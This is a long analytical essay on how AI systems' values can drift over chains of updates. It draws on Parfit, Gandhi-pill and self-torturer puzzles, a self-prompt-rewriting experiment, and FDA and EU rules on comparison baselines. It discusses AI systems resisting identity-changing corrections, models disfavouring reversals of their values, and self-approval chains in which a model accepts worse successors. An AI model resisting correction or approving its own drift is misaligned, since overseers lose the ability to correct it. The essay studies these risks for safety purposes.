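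This measure would be a poor guide for a developer. If every model on the market is honest, honesty adds almost nothing to an AI's distinct identity, but it may be the value the developer most wants to keep. A successor could score well by keeping private memories and an unusual sense of humour while losing its honesty.

Hendrycks distinguishes growth from "identity-breaking" upgrades. An AI that followed his theory would welcome new abilities that left its character and memories in place, but would strongly resist an update that erased them. He argues that this makes AI less dangerous, because such a system would not treat every shutdown or correction as death. However, if an AI's character is what has gone wrong, the necessary correction may be one it would resist.

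Hendrycks also holds that connectedness tends to fade over long series of updates. He cites the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It implies that if each version depends on the original only through the version before it, later versions cannot carry more information about the original than earlier ones did. The theorem does not require a loss, since exact copying loses nothing. It also does not apply if a developer reuses the original, for example by training version 15 on version 0's answers. Fading is therefore likely over many updates, but a developer can prevent or reverse it.

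An AI's interest in surviving also depends on what it takes itself to be. A system that identified with its current weights might regard replacement by a new version as death, while one that identified with its whole model family might regard it as growing older. The second attitude seems safer because it gives the AI less reason to resist an update. But belonging to a family is like being a relative in Parfit's comparison, and version 20 belongs to version 0's family even if they share no values. An AI that cared only about the family's survival would not object to losing all its present values.

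### Change for good reasons

Some people regard particular values as essential to who they are. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagines a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates in several years. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he asks her never to consent, and to regard him as someone else if he later asks her to. When he does ask, in middle age, she may feel that agreeing would betray the young man she married. The middle-aged man is continuous with the young one and probably shares many of his memories and habits, but for her the loss of one set of ideals outweighs these connections.

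The story gives no reason why his ideals faded. Suppose he had instead learned that speculators would cheat the peasants out of the land within a year, and that a trust would protect them better. He would then have good reason to revoke the document, giving up the plan but keeping the ideal behind it. Similarly, an assistant that learns that curt refusals drive people in distress to dangerous websites may start to answer more of their questions out of the same concern for their safety. If we counted its dispositions, we would record a loss, even though the value that explains its behaviour has survived.

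In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) proposes that a future AI agent develops freely if its own higher-order goals drive the change and the result fits a stable "personality frame". The frame contains the agent's basic reasoning abilities, lasting preferences and higher-order goals. More superficial traits can change, while this core changes "only slowly, if ever".

By this standard, the updates developers now make are not free development, because they come from outside the agent. For a developer, though, the source of a change matters less than its merits. It is an improvement if an outside correction stops an assistant from flattering people, and a change that fits an agent's own frame is harmful if the frame is bad.

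A core that changes slowly can still change completely. Suppose ten of the 100 dispositions form the frame, and every second update replaces one of them for reasons that fit the other nine. After 20 updates the whole frame is new, although every change was reasonable by the standards of the time. The same can happen if each version approves the next. For the frame to prevent this, changes must fit the *original* frame, so the core of the latest version must stay connected to the core of the first.

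## What if each version approves the next?

A developer might ask an AI system to check its own updates. An assistant that cares about honesty should be well placed to notice if a proposed successor cares less about it, and could then reject the update. But even if every version approves the next, version 0 might not approve of version 30.

Even if each version approves the next, the first might not approve the last, because approval is not transitive. Closeness isn't transitive either, even if the same testers measure every version in the same way. With approval, the judge also changes. Version 0 judges version 1, but version 1 judges version 2 and may apply a different standard. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, warns that a revised mechanism for choosing updates may have different preferences from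 the old one or relax its criteria. Anyone who relied on guarantees about the old mechanism has to check whether they still hold.

### Gandhi and the pills

The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the problem with a story in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die. Then someone offers him a million dollars to take a pill that would make him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He accepts because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and could give the money to charity, but then he gets the same offer again.

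Suppose the original Gandhi would take five pills and stop, because below 95 per cent he can't be sure of living by his ideals. The Gandhi who decides on the sixth pill has already taken five, so he cares slightly less about pacifism and thinks 90 per cent would be fine. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor up to five points below himself, Gandhi will keep taking pills until he has no reluctance left.

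| Gandhi who decides | Lowest level he accepts | Would the original Gandhi accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | yes |
| 95% | 90% | no |
| 90% | 85% | no |
| 5% | 0% | no |

The original Gandhi approves of the 95 per cent Gandhi, who approves of the 90 per cent Gandhi, but the original does not approve of the 90 per cent Gandhi. If the original could decide about every pill, he would stop after the fifth.

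Gandhi keeps taking pills because each one earns him money, because he looks only a few pills ahead, and because each pill changes the values he uses to judge the next. Without the money, he would have no reason to start. If he looked further ahead, he would see that the first pill leads to the hundredth. A developer can easily reproduce all three conditions. Each update fixes a fault or pleases customers, the release check covers only that update, and earlier updates have already changed the version doing the checking.

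A moving standard can also make each step bigger than the last. The earlier ceiling of n × e on the total change assumed one tolerance, e, for the whole series. Suppose instead that version 0 accepts a one-point fall in candour and each later version accepts a fall 10 per cent larger than its predecessor did. Candour may then have fallen by 16 points after 10 updates and 98 points after 25, compared with 10 and 25 points under a fixed one-point tolerance.

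### Drawing a line in advance

Alexander suggests that Gandhi choose a stopping point and bind himself to it before he takes the first pill. He could swear an oath to take only five. If he doesn't trust his later self to keep it, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth.

A developer who wants to limit drift can choose an arbitrary line, such as 95 per cent, without first discovering where "the same values" ends. Similarly, someone who is playing a computer game and has work the next day can resolve to stop at midnight, even though nothing special happens then. The resolution lets them treat the choice at midnight as one between stopping and probably playing all night. Without it, they would be choosing between stopping at midnight and stopping at ten past, and they would always prefer ten past. Midnight works better than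 12:10 because it stands out, which makes it harder to replace with another time.

The 95 per cent Gandhi would like to make a new commitment at 90 per cent, so the original commitment works only if he cannot undo it. A limit that an AI system can edit is like an oath Gandhi can release himself from, while a limit that people outside the system control is more like the possessions held by his friend.

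A commenter on a later post, *Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking*, objected that using such lines against changes in values enforces the old behaviour without preserving the values behind it, so the later self ends up living by rules it no longer believes in. The post's author replied that, in people, keeping a rule strengthens the value behind it, because virtues are habits. The commenter accepted that this happens but thought coercion was the larger effect, since people need discipline mainly where their values and behaviour already conflict. The commenter withdrew the objection for cases where preventing drift matters much more than the suffering coercion causes.

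For AI systems, the complaint about coercion depends on whether they have interests, but the other half of the objection applies either way. An assistant could stay above a required refusal rate while its other tendencies changed, and the developer would find out only when a situation arose that the rule did not cover. A rigid rule would also block changes made for good reasons. The post advises changing a rule openly, after checking that the new one gives better results, and never simply breaking it. In an approval chain, someone other than the version bound by the rule would have to make that decision.

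The post also advises against drawing lines on measurable results, because people then aim at the measure. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that repeated updates can make things worse even if the measure never changes. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks and a time limit, and version 0 solves all ten but too slowly to score. Each update makes the system fast on one task and unable to do another, so its score rises by one while the number of tasks it can solve falls by one. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, but the system can solve only five of the ten tasks. This can happen without anyone cheating or changing the standard, because the benchmark doesn't count slow solutions. A longer time limit would have revealed the loss.

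### Sliding with fixed preferences

A person can also reach an outcome they reject through steps that each seemed worthwhile, without any change in values. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagines someone who wears a device that passes electric current through the body. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the case, the device has settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week the wearer may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but can never permanently go back down. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so moving up always seems worthwhile. At setting 1,000 the wearer has $10 million but is in excruciating pain, and would rather be at 0 with nothing.

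The self-torturer wants money and comfort from beginning to end. These preferences are intransitive because each setting is preferred to the one below it, yet the first is preferred to the last. With these preferences, a self-torturer who compares only neighbouring settings will keep moving up until the last one.

The main difference between the two cases is that the self-torturer regrets the outcome and the murderous Gandhi does not. The philosopher Michael Bratman proposes making a plan and keeping to it if abandoning it would lead to later regret. Such a plan would stop the self-torturer at a tolerable setting, but not Gandhi, who can correctly predict that he will feel no regret. Similarly, if small losses have accumulated while an AI's standards stayed the same, asking the latest version to compare itself with the first may reveal them. The latest version may prefer itself, however,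 if its standards have changed too.

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy deny that the self-torturer can always move up a setting without expecting more pain. In their variant of the puzzle, discussed in Tenenbaum and Raffman's *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, the wearer first tries the settings many times and describes how each one feels. Some neighbouring settings must differ slightly in how often they get a given description. The wearer might call one "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next 4 per cent. The wearer should therefore expect a little more pain at the higher setting, and at some point the extra money no longer makes up for it.

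Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the puzzle remains if the risk is the same each time. Suppose every cigarette has the same small chance of causing a cancerous mutation. A smoker who thinks the next one is worth the risk has the same reason to smoke the one after it. Similarly, if every update has an independent 1 per cent chance of destroying some important value, each may look worth making, but after 100 updates there is a 63 per cent chance that the value is gone.

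Their own solution starts from projects such as writing a book. No single hour of work is essential, but someone who always finds something better to do will never finish. A rational writer may therefore work on the book even when something else would be better at that moment, and must do so often enough to finish it. Likewise, a developer who wants a candid assistant must reject enough small losses of candour to keep it candid, though it need not reject any particular one. This works only while the developer still wants a candid assistant. It would not help Gandhi, because the pills weaken the goal that gives him a reason to stop.

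### Inattention

In law and politics, small steps often pass because nobody examines them closely. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) calls the result a "small change tolerance slippery slope". Voters have little time, so they ignore minor proposals or defer to experts. The media prefer a new story to another small step in an old one. People who might object keep quiet because they don't want to look petty or extreme.

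Courts can move in the same way. A judge will probably accept a pattern of four similar precedents quickly, but is more sceptical of a precedent far from the others. The law may therefore move from A to D through B and C, even if no court would have moved it there directly.

Volokh distinguishes this from attitude-altering slopes, where one decision changes what people think of the next. These slopes are much closer to Gandhi's case. For example, compulsory gun registration might lead people to see owning a gun as a privilege, which would make them more willing to accept confiscation.

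| Case | Why each step passes | Does the standard change? | Is the last stage acceptable to whoever reaches it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi | Each Gandhi accepts a slightly worse successor | yes | yes |
| The self-torturer | The extra pain is too small to feel | no | no |
| Small change tolerance | Nobody looks closely | no | no, once people notice |

A release team could approve a large change step by step through inattention, even if an AI system had no say in its own updates. Reviewers might defer to the engineers who made a small change, or hesitate to delay a release over two points of candour. Volokh suggests a presumption against small changes unless their benefits are large, but people will then sometimes reject a good change for fear of what might follow. Firm limits can make this less likely. If a constitution protects gun ownership, voters can accept a minor restriction with less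 worry that a ban will follow. Similarly, a firm limit on total drift would make it safer for a developer to accept small updates. Volokh argues mostly from hypothetical examples, so he explains how slippery slopes could work but not how common they are.

### Exact and approximate goals

A system that kept its goals exactly the same through every update would not slide as Gandhi does. Exact sameness is transitive, so every version would have version 0's goals. Each version would also judge updates by the same standard, so version 0 would have approved any update that version 29 correctly approves, given the same information.

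In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) concluded that an ideally rational agent can safely have the power to change itself if and only if it anticipates the consequences of changing itself and judges the future by its current utility function. The utility function scores every possible future by how good it is. A Gandhi who met both conditions would foresee his later selves' choices and judge them by his present pacifism, so he would refuse the first pill unless he could make sure of stopping in time.

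Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that this safety disappears if the agent is only nearly rational. Their agent sometimes chooses an action that is worse than the best one, but by no more than a small amount ε. It also discounts the future, so that a benefit one step later counts only γ times as much as the same benefit now, where γ is less than 1. If the most it can gain in one step is 1, its worst possible loss after t steps is roughly:

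min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The loss can grow exponentially because discounting makes a large future loss look small today. For example, if ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the agent can gain at most 10 after discounting. The possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, 0.21 at the thirtieth and 5 at the sixtieth, and by the sixty-seventh the agent could lose everything.

In these models, a small error in an agent's goal can do less damage than a small error in preserving it. An agent that chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function keeps that function exactly, so its loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however long it runs.

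These are worst cases for agents that can change themselves without limit and that nobody can correct. Tětek and colleagues show that limiting the error at each step does not guarantee that the total error will stay acceptably small. They do not predict that real systems will deteriorate as quickly as in these cases.

### Models that rewrote their own prompts

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Oleg Stroganov gave six models the tools to revise their own system prompts, starting from an empty one. A model read its current prompt, drafted a new one, tried it out in conversations and decided whether to adopt it. It could also declare that no further change was worthwhile. In one task the model had to create a better version of itself, in another it had to create a happier version, and a third task set no goal. Each model did each task three times, for a total of 54 runs. Most runs had a limit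 of 20 revisions, but Stroganov extended one of GPT-4o's to 101.

For the improvement task, Stroganov also checked whether the adopted prompts were better. The model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and again under the new one. Running under the old prompt, it then chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced each. It judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times.

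| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

This test could not distinguish GPT-4o's old and new prompts in any of the 20 cases, which ranged from its first revision to its 96th. The paper concludes that GPT-4o's answers stayed the same while its prompt kept changing, but the comparisons don't establish that. They covered only neighbouring prompts, not the first and the 96th. Two answers can also differ without either being consistently better.

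GPT-5.1 showed a different weakness in self-approval, because it applied an unchanged standard badly. It adopted new prompts that it more often rejected than accepted in a blind comparison under its old prompt. In 631 notes on their decisions in this task, the models never considered that a difference between two test conversations might be due to chance.

In one of GPT-4o's three runs of the happiness task, early revisions of the prompt still included the words "As an AI". By the tenth revision, all references to AI were gone, and the final prompt began, "In the boundless dance of existence, I find deep joy". The final prompt in another run also didn't describe an AI, while the third run's mentioned a "digital being".

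These results come from different runs with different tasks, so together they don't show that GPT-4o lost its identity through steps too small to notice. Stroganov did not make blind comparisons in the happiness task, and the steps there may have been quite noticeable.

Some stated values lasted much better. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs for every model, and GPT-4o's prompts kept this vocabulary through more than 100 revisions. The wording was less stable from one revision to the next. In 22 of the 54 runs, the prompts at some point lost all their words for at least one of honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty.

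Apart from the blind comparisons, the study mostly measures what the prompts say rather than how the models behave under them. The models' weights never changed. Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any self-written prompt, and each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than the other models' answers. The lasting values therefore probably came from the original training, which the revisions could not change. A system that could retrain itself would not have this fixed source of values.

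### Large reversals and small ones

Approval chains might be safer if AI systems objected to changes in their values. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found some sign that they do. The paper used models' choices between pairs of outcomes to estimate how highly each model valued each outcome. It then described futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and estimated how highly the model valued those futures. The severity of a reversal was the gap between the two outcomes' original values. Larger models tended to give lower values to futures with more severe reversals.

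This tendency offers little protection against small changes, because the finding is that models dislike mild reversals less than severe ones. Suppose a model values honesty 9 points above flattery, and each update reduces that gap by 2 points. The first four updates take the gap to 7, 5, 3 and 1 without reversing the preference, and the fifth takes it to −1. After the fourth update, the model values honesty only 1 point above flattery, so it would count the reversal as mild, although version 0 would have given it a severity of 9.

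Mazeika and colleagues stress that their results do not show current models actively resisting changes to their values. If future systems did act on such preferences, drift could be easier than correction. After four more updates of the same size, the model would value flattery 9 points above honesty. Restoring the original preference in one update would then be a severe reversal by the model's new standard, even though the model had accepted every update that made the correction necessary.

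## Which earlier version should a new one be compared with?

If each version's approval of the next does not protect the first version's values, someone has to compare versions by a standard that does not change with them. The developer must then choose which earlier version to compare the new one with. A previous-version test uses the version being replaced, while a fixed-baseline test uses the same reference version every time. SafeAnchor, the training method described earlier, used one test of each kind.

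### Four rules and one series

An assistant initially gives the honest answer in 90 per cent of test conversations. The table shows how its candour changes over 20 updates. We assume for now that the tests measure candour exactly and that the developer releases every version regardless of the results.

| Updates | Change at each update | Candour afterwards | Distance from version 0 | Total movement so far |
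|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | −1 | 83% | 7 | 7 |
| 8 to 12 | +1 | 88% | 2 | 12 |
| 13 | −6 | 82% | 8 | 18 |
| 14 to 20 | −1 | 75% | 15 | 25 |

An update fails the previous-version test if it changes candour by more than 3 points. A version fails the fixed-baseline test if its candour is more than 10 points from version 0's. A developer can also apply both tests, or use a cumulative budget that starts at 10 points and shrinks by the size of every change, whether up or down. The developer then rejects any update that would take the budget below zero.

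| Rule | What fails | What the rule misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-version test | Update 13 | Passes all the slow falls |
| Fixed-baseline test | Versions 16 to 20 | Passes the six-point drop at update 13 |
| Both tests | Update 13 and versions 16 to 20 | Passes the fall and recovery over updates 1 to 12 |
| Budget of 10 points | Every update from the 11th on | Rejects two updates that restore candour |

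The previous-version test compares each version only with the one before it. Even if the developer had withdrawn update 13, candour could have kept falling a point at a time until none was left, without any update failing the test. In Parfit's terms, this test checks for continuity, while a fixed-baseline test is closer to checking for connectedness.

The fixed-baseline test passes version 13 because its 82 per cent candour is within 10 points of the baseline's 90. But users went from an assistant with 88 per cent candour to a noticeably less candid one overnight. The test allows jumps of up to 20 points between consecutive versions, since 80 and 100 per cent both pass. A sudden drop is also worth investigating because whatever went wrong in training may have affected tendencies the test does not measure.

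Both tests together catch the jump and the long drift but not the early fall to 83 per cent, which later updates mostly reversed. A developer might reasonably accept missing it, although the results of Elcock and colleagues suggest that a recovered score is weak evidence that the earlier change is gone.

The budget counts this movement. By the triangle inequality, the distance from version 0 cannot exceed the total movement, so a developer who keeps to a 10-point budget knows that every approved version is within 10 points of version 0 without testing version 0 again. This is useful if that version is no longer available. But the budget runs out at update 11, which raises candour from 86 to 87 per cent. The developer would have to reject this correction because the earlier updates that made it necessary had used up the budget.

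It could count only falls against the budget, which would then last until update 13, when the falls add up to 13 points. Or it could also let corrections restore points. For a single score, the amount used would then equal the net fall since version 0, so the budget would be a fixed-baseline test for falls.

Test error affects the budget most. If testers use 1,000 new conversations for each version, the scores of two versions that both have exactly 90 per cent candour will differ by about one point on average by chance. Ten updates that changed nothing would therefore use up the whole budget. The fixed-baseline test avoids this problem because it compares each version directly with version 0, so the errors do not add up.

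### A chain of cleared devices

Under US medical device regulation, a new product often needs only to resemble an earlier one. Most medical AI software reaches the market through a process called 510(k), in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a new device if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as its predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market as the equivalent of a still earlier device, and so on.

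These comparisons form the same kind of chain as comparisons with a previous version, although the predicate can be another company's product and the applicant chooses which one to cite. *Left to Their Own Devices*, an analysis of problems in device review, traces a chain that began with a system for detecting illicit drugs, cleared in 1995. In 2005 the FDA cleared software that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders as equivalent to the drug test. In 2008 it cleared a test that identifies where a cancer originated as equivalent to the autoimmune software. All three use a computer program to compare samples with a database, but few people would call a cancer test equivalent to a drug test.

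Researchers call this "predicate creep". Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, describe it as a cycle in which the FDA repeatedly clears devices whose technology or target in the body differs slightly from the predicate's. They propose detecting it by checking whether the FDA's product codes and classifications change along a chain of predicates. They tried this on one surgical robot, the da Vinci Si, and found evidence of creep.

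*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter et al., 2023) studied AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third originated from devices without any AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain of earlier devices used for comparison.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024) traced the predicate chains of 98 AI devices that help doctors read medical images. One chain starts with OsteoDetect, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to detect bone fractures. The maker of Transpara, which detects breast lesions, cited OsteoDetect as its predicate. Transpara then became the most common predicate for later breast devices, and the same chain also led to a device for prostate cancer. In another chain, a device that looks for coronary artery disease on ultrasound has a predicate that looks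 for breast lesions on ultrasound.

Youssef and colleagues found no mismatch in function, however, among the 67 triage devices, which flag urgent cases and all trace back to a single original. That finding depends on how broadly one describes a function, because the devices cover different parts of the body. Similarly, comparing the drug test with the cancer test looks reasonable if their function is described as "comparing a sample with a database".

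The version used for comparison also changes quickly. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined the AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. The typical predicate, or comparison device, had been on the market for only 2.2 years. Of 141 different predicates, 91 used AI, and only 14 were used for more than one of that year's new devices. Most companies therefore compared their product with a recent one that nobody else used for comparison that year, which makes it hard to see how much a whole family of devices has changed.

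These studies show that a chain of accepted comparisons can end far from where it began, but they don't show that the resulting devices are unsafe. A breast cancer detector may work well even if an earlier device in its chain detected fractures. Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI, although faults lead to recalls only if someone notices them. The studies also measure changes in purpose and technology, which are easier to see than a gradual loss of candour.

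### When a maker changes its own device

The FDA recommends a different rule for a company that modifies a device it already sells. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new clearance, but small changes do not. *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) recommends that manufacturers compare every modified device with the one in their most recent clearance, not with the version before the latest change. They should submit a new application when the cumulative effect of the changes reaches that threshold. *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) applies the same principle to changes other than software. Neither document is legally binding, but the regulation they interpret is.

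If the assistant in the 20-update example were a medical device and a change of more than 10 points counted as significant, its maker would have to apply for a new clearance at version 16, although that version differs from version 15 by only one point. If each version were compared only with the one before it, using the same threshold, the maker would never have to apply.

The FDA's rule also covers some cases that a simple distance limit leaves open. Improvements can require review too, because a significant effect can be positive or negative. A manufacturer that makes several changes at once should assess them separately and together, so it cannot avoid review by dividing a large change into small parts. A change that only returns a device to its cleared specification will probably not need a new application, so the rule, unlike the budget, does not discourage corrections.

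However, the baseline lasts only until the next clearance. After that, the company compares new changes with the newly cleared device. To get that clearance, it has to show equivalence to a predicate, which puts the device back in the chain. The FDA therefore uses a fixed baseline between clearances and a chain from one clearance to the next, and it points out that these are different comparisons.

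### "No significant degradation"

Some AI safety proposals also compare a new version with the previous one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) provides reusable patterns for such arguments, including one for systems that keep changing. The main claim in that pattern is that the system "remains acceptably safe" after an update. One supporting argument is that safety benchmarks show "no statistically significant degradation compared to prior version or alternative system".

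A long series of updates can pass this test at every step and still end with a large, obvious loss, as the refusal example showed. The test also makes approval easier for developers who collect less evidence. With 200 conversations per version, a fall in candour from 90 to 86 per cent is not statistically significant, so the update passes.

Another of the paper's patterns uses a better test, called non-inferiority. The developer first sets a margin, such as 3 points, and then has to show with a stated level of confidence that any loss is smaller than the margin. In the example with 200 conversations, even identical scores would not be enough, because the sample is so small that the true loss could easily be more than 3 points. This gives developers a reason to run larger tests. But losses can still accumulate, since 20 updates that each lose just under 3 points could lose almost 60 in total.

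Lee and colleagues also describe an argument that a new model "meets or exceeds" the safety benchmarks of its predecessors. If developers could establish this exactly, it would prevent a gradual decline, because "at least as good as" is transitive. In practice, because tests have error, developers must allow some margin, and any margin lets losses accumulate across versions.

The pattern for changing systems also requires safety indicators, measured continually, to stay within bounds that the developer declared in advance. If those bounds stay the same from one update to the next, they work like a fixed baseline, so a developer who follows the whole pattern applies both kinds of test. How well this protects against gradual change depends largely on which tendencies the indicators cover and on whether anyone widens the bounds when a version is about to cross them.

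### Distance from deployment

In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) propose a baseline rule for deciding when to tell users about a change. They focus on updates that leave users unable to understand why the same input now produces a different output. Telling users about every update would overwhelm them with information, but without any notice they would be relying on a system that no longer behaves as they expect.

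Their rule starts with a list of measurements, such as accuracy, robustness and the effectiveness of human oversight. Write m(t₀) for the results when the system was deployed and m(tᵢ) for the results after update i. The provider has to disclose the update if:

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

Δ measures how different the two sets of results are, and ε is a threshold that depends on how people use the system. The simplest choice of Δ adds up the sizes of the differences. In an example with five updates, the first two stay within the threshold, and the last three exceed it and require disclosure. All five versions still meet the requirements for staying in use, because the threshold is meant to reveal changes that matter to users well before the system becomes unacceptable.

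The paper's main example is a system that helps doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient, transfer them to a specialist centre, or monitor them. After eight months, new software on the hospitals' scanners changes the images, so the provider retrains the system. Its overall accuracy improves slightly, but it now recommends a transfer more often for some elderly patients, and borderline cases change category more often. Doctors who had learned when to trust the system no longer know this as well as they think. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a short notice on the screen that names the affected patients, with fuller records for auditors.

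The rule would trigger that notice only if the provider had thought to measure recommendations for older patients separately before the problem appeared. If the provider measured only overall accuracy, the update would look like a small improvement.

The choice of baseline is also doubtful for this purpose. Doctors care about how the system differs from the one they are used to, which after several updates is no longer the one first deployed. Suppose the assistant in the 20-update example has reached 75 per cent candour and the developer restores version 0. The distance from the baseline is now zero, so the rule requires no disclosure, although users face a change of 15 points overnight. The rule also misses the drop at update 13 if the threshold is 10 points. To warn users about sudden changes, a provider needs to compare each version with the previous one as well. The formula allows this,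 because Δ can compare the results from any two times.

### The assessed system in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also uses an earlier state of the system as its reference, but only for high-risk systems, whose purpose makes them sensitive for safety or rights. It would therefore not cover every assistant. The provider must assess a high-risk system against the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. Under Article 3(23) and Recital 128, the system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system, or one that the provider did not foresee in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements.

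This rule sets a baseline but does not measure how far a system has moved from it. A system can change a lot without a new assessment if it still complies, and a small change can require one if it breaks a requirement. For systems that continue to learn, the rule also exempts changes that the provider planned and documented in the initial assessment. Similarly, the FDA can approve a company's plan for specified future updates. Almarie and colleagues found such plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024.

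How well these plans prevent drift depends on their wording. A plan that lets accuracy fall by two points at each retraining allows a chain of small losses that can add up, whereas a plan that requires accuracy to stay above 90 per cent sets a fixed limit. Like other limits set in advance, this one works only if the provider cannot quietly change it later.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (Ferrario, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a hospital AI system that sorts emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak of a respiratory disease, the provider retrains the system every night for about a month, adds rules to reduce unfairness between age groups, and changes how it explains its decisions. The hospital's own engineers modify it too. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that the system is the same. Many of the doctors think it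 is so different that it needs a full reassessment. Both sides have some evidence, and comparing the system with the version before the previous night's update would not settle their dispute.

### Sorting versions into levels

Ferrario answers such disputes with a criterion he set out a year earlier in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). Under this criterion, an AI system at one time is the same system as at another if and only if it has the same function, the same list of requirements for working properly, and the same level of trustworthiness, which summarises how well it meets those requirements. In the hospital case, the new fairness rules change the list of requirements, so the updated system is no longer the same system unless the provider had planned for those rules.

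Ferrario's simplest example has only one requirement, accuracy, and three levels:

| Accuracy | Level |
|---|---|
| 90% or more | 1 |
| 70% to just under 90% | 0.5 |
| below 70% | 0 |

The criterion is transitive because it requires equal levels, not similar scores. Ferrario notes that a criterion based on the distance between levels would easily violate transitivity. His levels work like the bands of candour discussed earlier and have the same drawback. A fall in accuracy from 90.1 to 89.9 per cent ends the system's existence, but one from 89.9 to 70.1 per cent does not.

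If we use the same levels for candour in the 20-update example, version 0 is at level 1 and all the later versions are at level 0.5. The first update lowers candour by only one point, but it replaces the original system with a new one. The other 19 updates preserve the new system, including update 13, which lowers candour by six points. The new system persists until candour has fallen to 75 per cent. A developer who used this criterion to decide when to investigate would investigate at the wrong time.

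Ferrario replies to a related worry, that systems would keep going in and out of existence, by suggesting that the levels can be defined so that small variations do not affect them. This can work for a system well inside a level. But as long as there is more than one level, some versions will be close to a boundary, and moving the boundary only changes which versions those are. If the boundary is 90 per cent accuracy and a system's true accuracy is exactly 90 per cent, about half of its test results will fall below it by chance.

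Ferrario describes a fitness app that becomes less trustworthy because of a fault and returns to its original level after engineers replace its model. The formula compares levels only at the two chosen times, so the repaired app would seem to count as the original. But Ferrario also requires a continuous path between the two times, and he concludes that the original app did not persist. He compares the case to taking a watch apart and reassembling it, which he thinks produces a different watch from the same parts. On this view, a system that falls below 90 per cent even briefly ceases to exist, and no repair can bring it back. This may be defensible as an account of identity, but a developer deciding whether to release the repaired app needs to know whether it works properly now.

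Levels are more useful when combined with a measure of distance. In their joint paper, Ferrario and Hatherley use levels to decide whether a system can stay in use, and the disclosure rule to reveal large changes within a level. A fall from 89.9 to 70.1 per cent would then leave the system at the same level but still require an announcement. The boundary at 90 per cent is still just as arbitrary, but less depends on it.

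### The case against a fixed baseline

A fixed baseline makes the first version the standard, even if that version was bad. Suppose version 0 flatters users and gives the honest answer in only 70 per cent of conversations. If the test allows a change of at most 10 points from version 0, an update that raises this figure to 85 per cent fails, while one that lowers it to 61 per cent passes. The test will reject any correction that large for as long as the developer keeps the baseline.

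The developer can easily answer part of this objection by limiting only changes for the worse. Ferrario and Hatherley similarly allow a provider to count losses more heavily than gains. This approach works for candour, if more is always better, but not for tendencies that can be wrong in both directions. An assistant that refuses more requests may be safer, or it may be turning away people who need medical information, and someone has to decide which has happened.

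The objection is harder to answer when circumstances change. After the scanner upgrade in the stroke example, a system that still behaved exactly as it did at deployment would have been suited to images the hospitals no longer produced. For this reason, Ferrario and Hatherley reject stopping updates. A developer may also revise its intentions, as OpenAI did with its Model Spec, and then no longer want a perfect match with version 0. Or a new version may be able to do things that version 0 could not, such as carrying out a long task on a user's computer. Version 0 then has no score for how careful it is in such tasks, so the two versions can't be compared on this.

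A developer could instead test each new version against a written standard that describes the intended values. This avoids preserving the faults of version 0, and for some purposes it is the better test. But a standard such as "be candid" does not specify how much candour is enough, and testers who rely on it can become more lenient without noticing. Scores from an old version give them something definite to check their judgments against, so a developer has reason to keep a baseline even if it does not want every new version to match it.

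### Resetting the baseline

The natural reply to the objection is that the developer can reset the baseline for a good reason. If version 10 is better than version 0, the developer should compare later versions with version 10. This lets the system improve while limiting unplanned drift.

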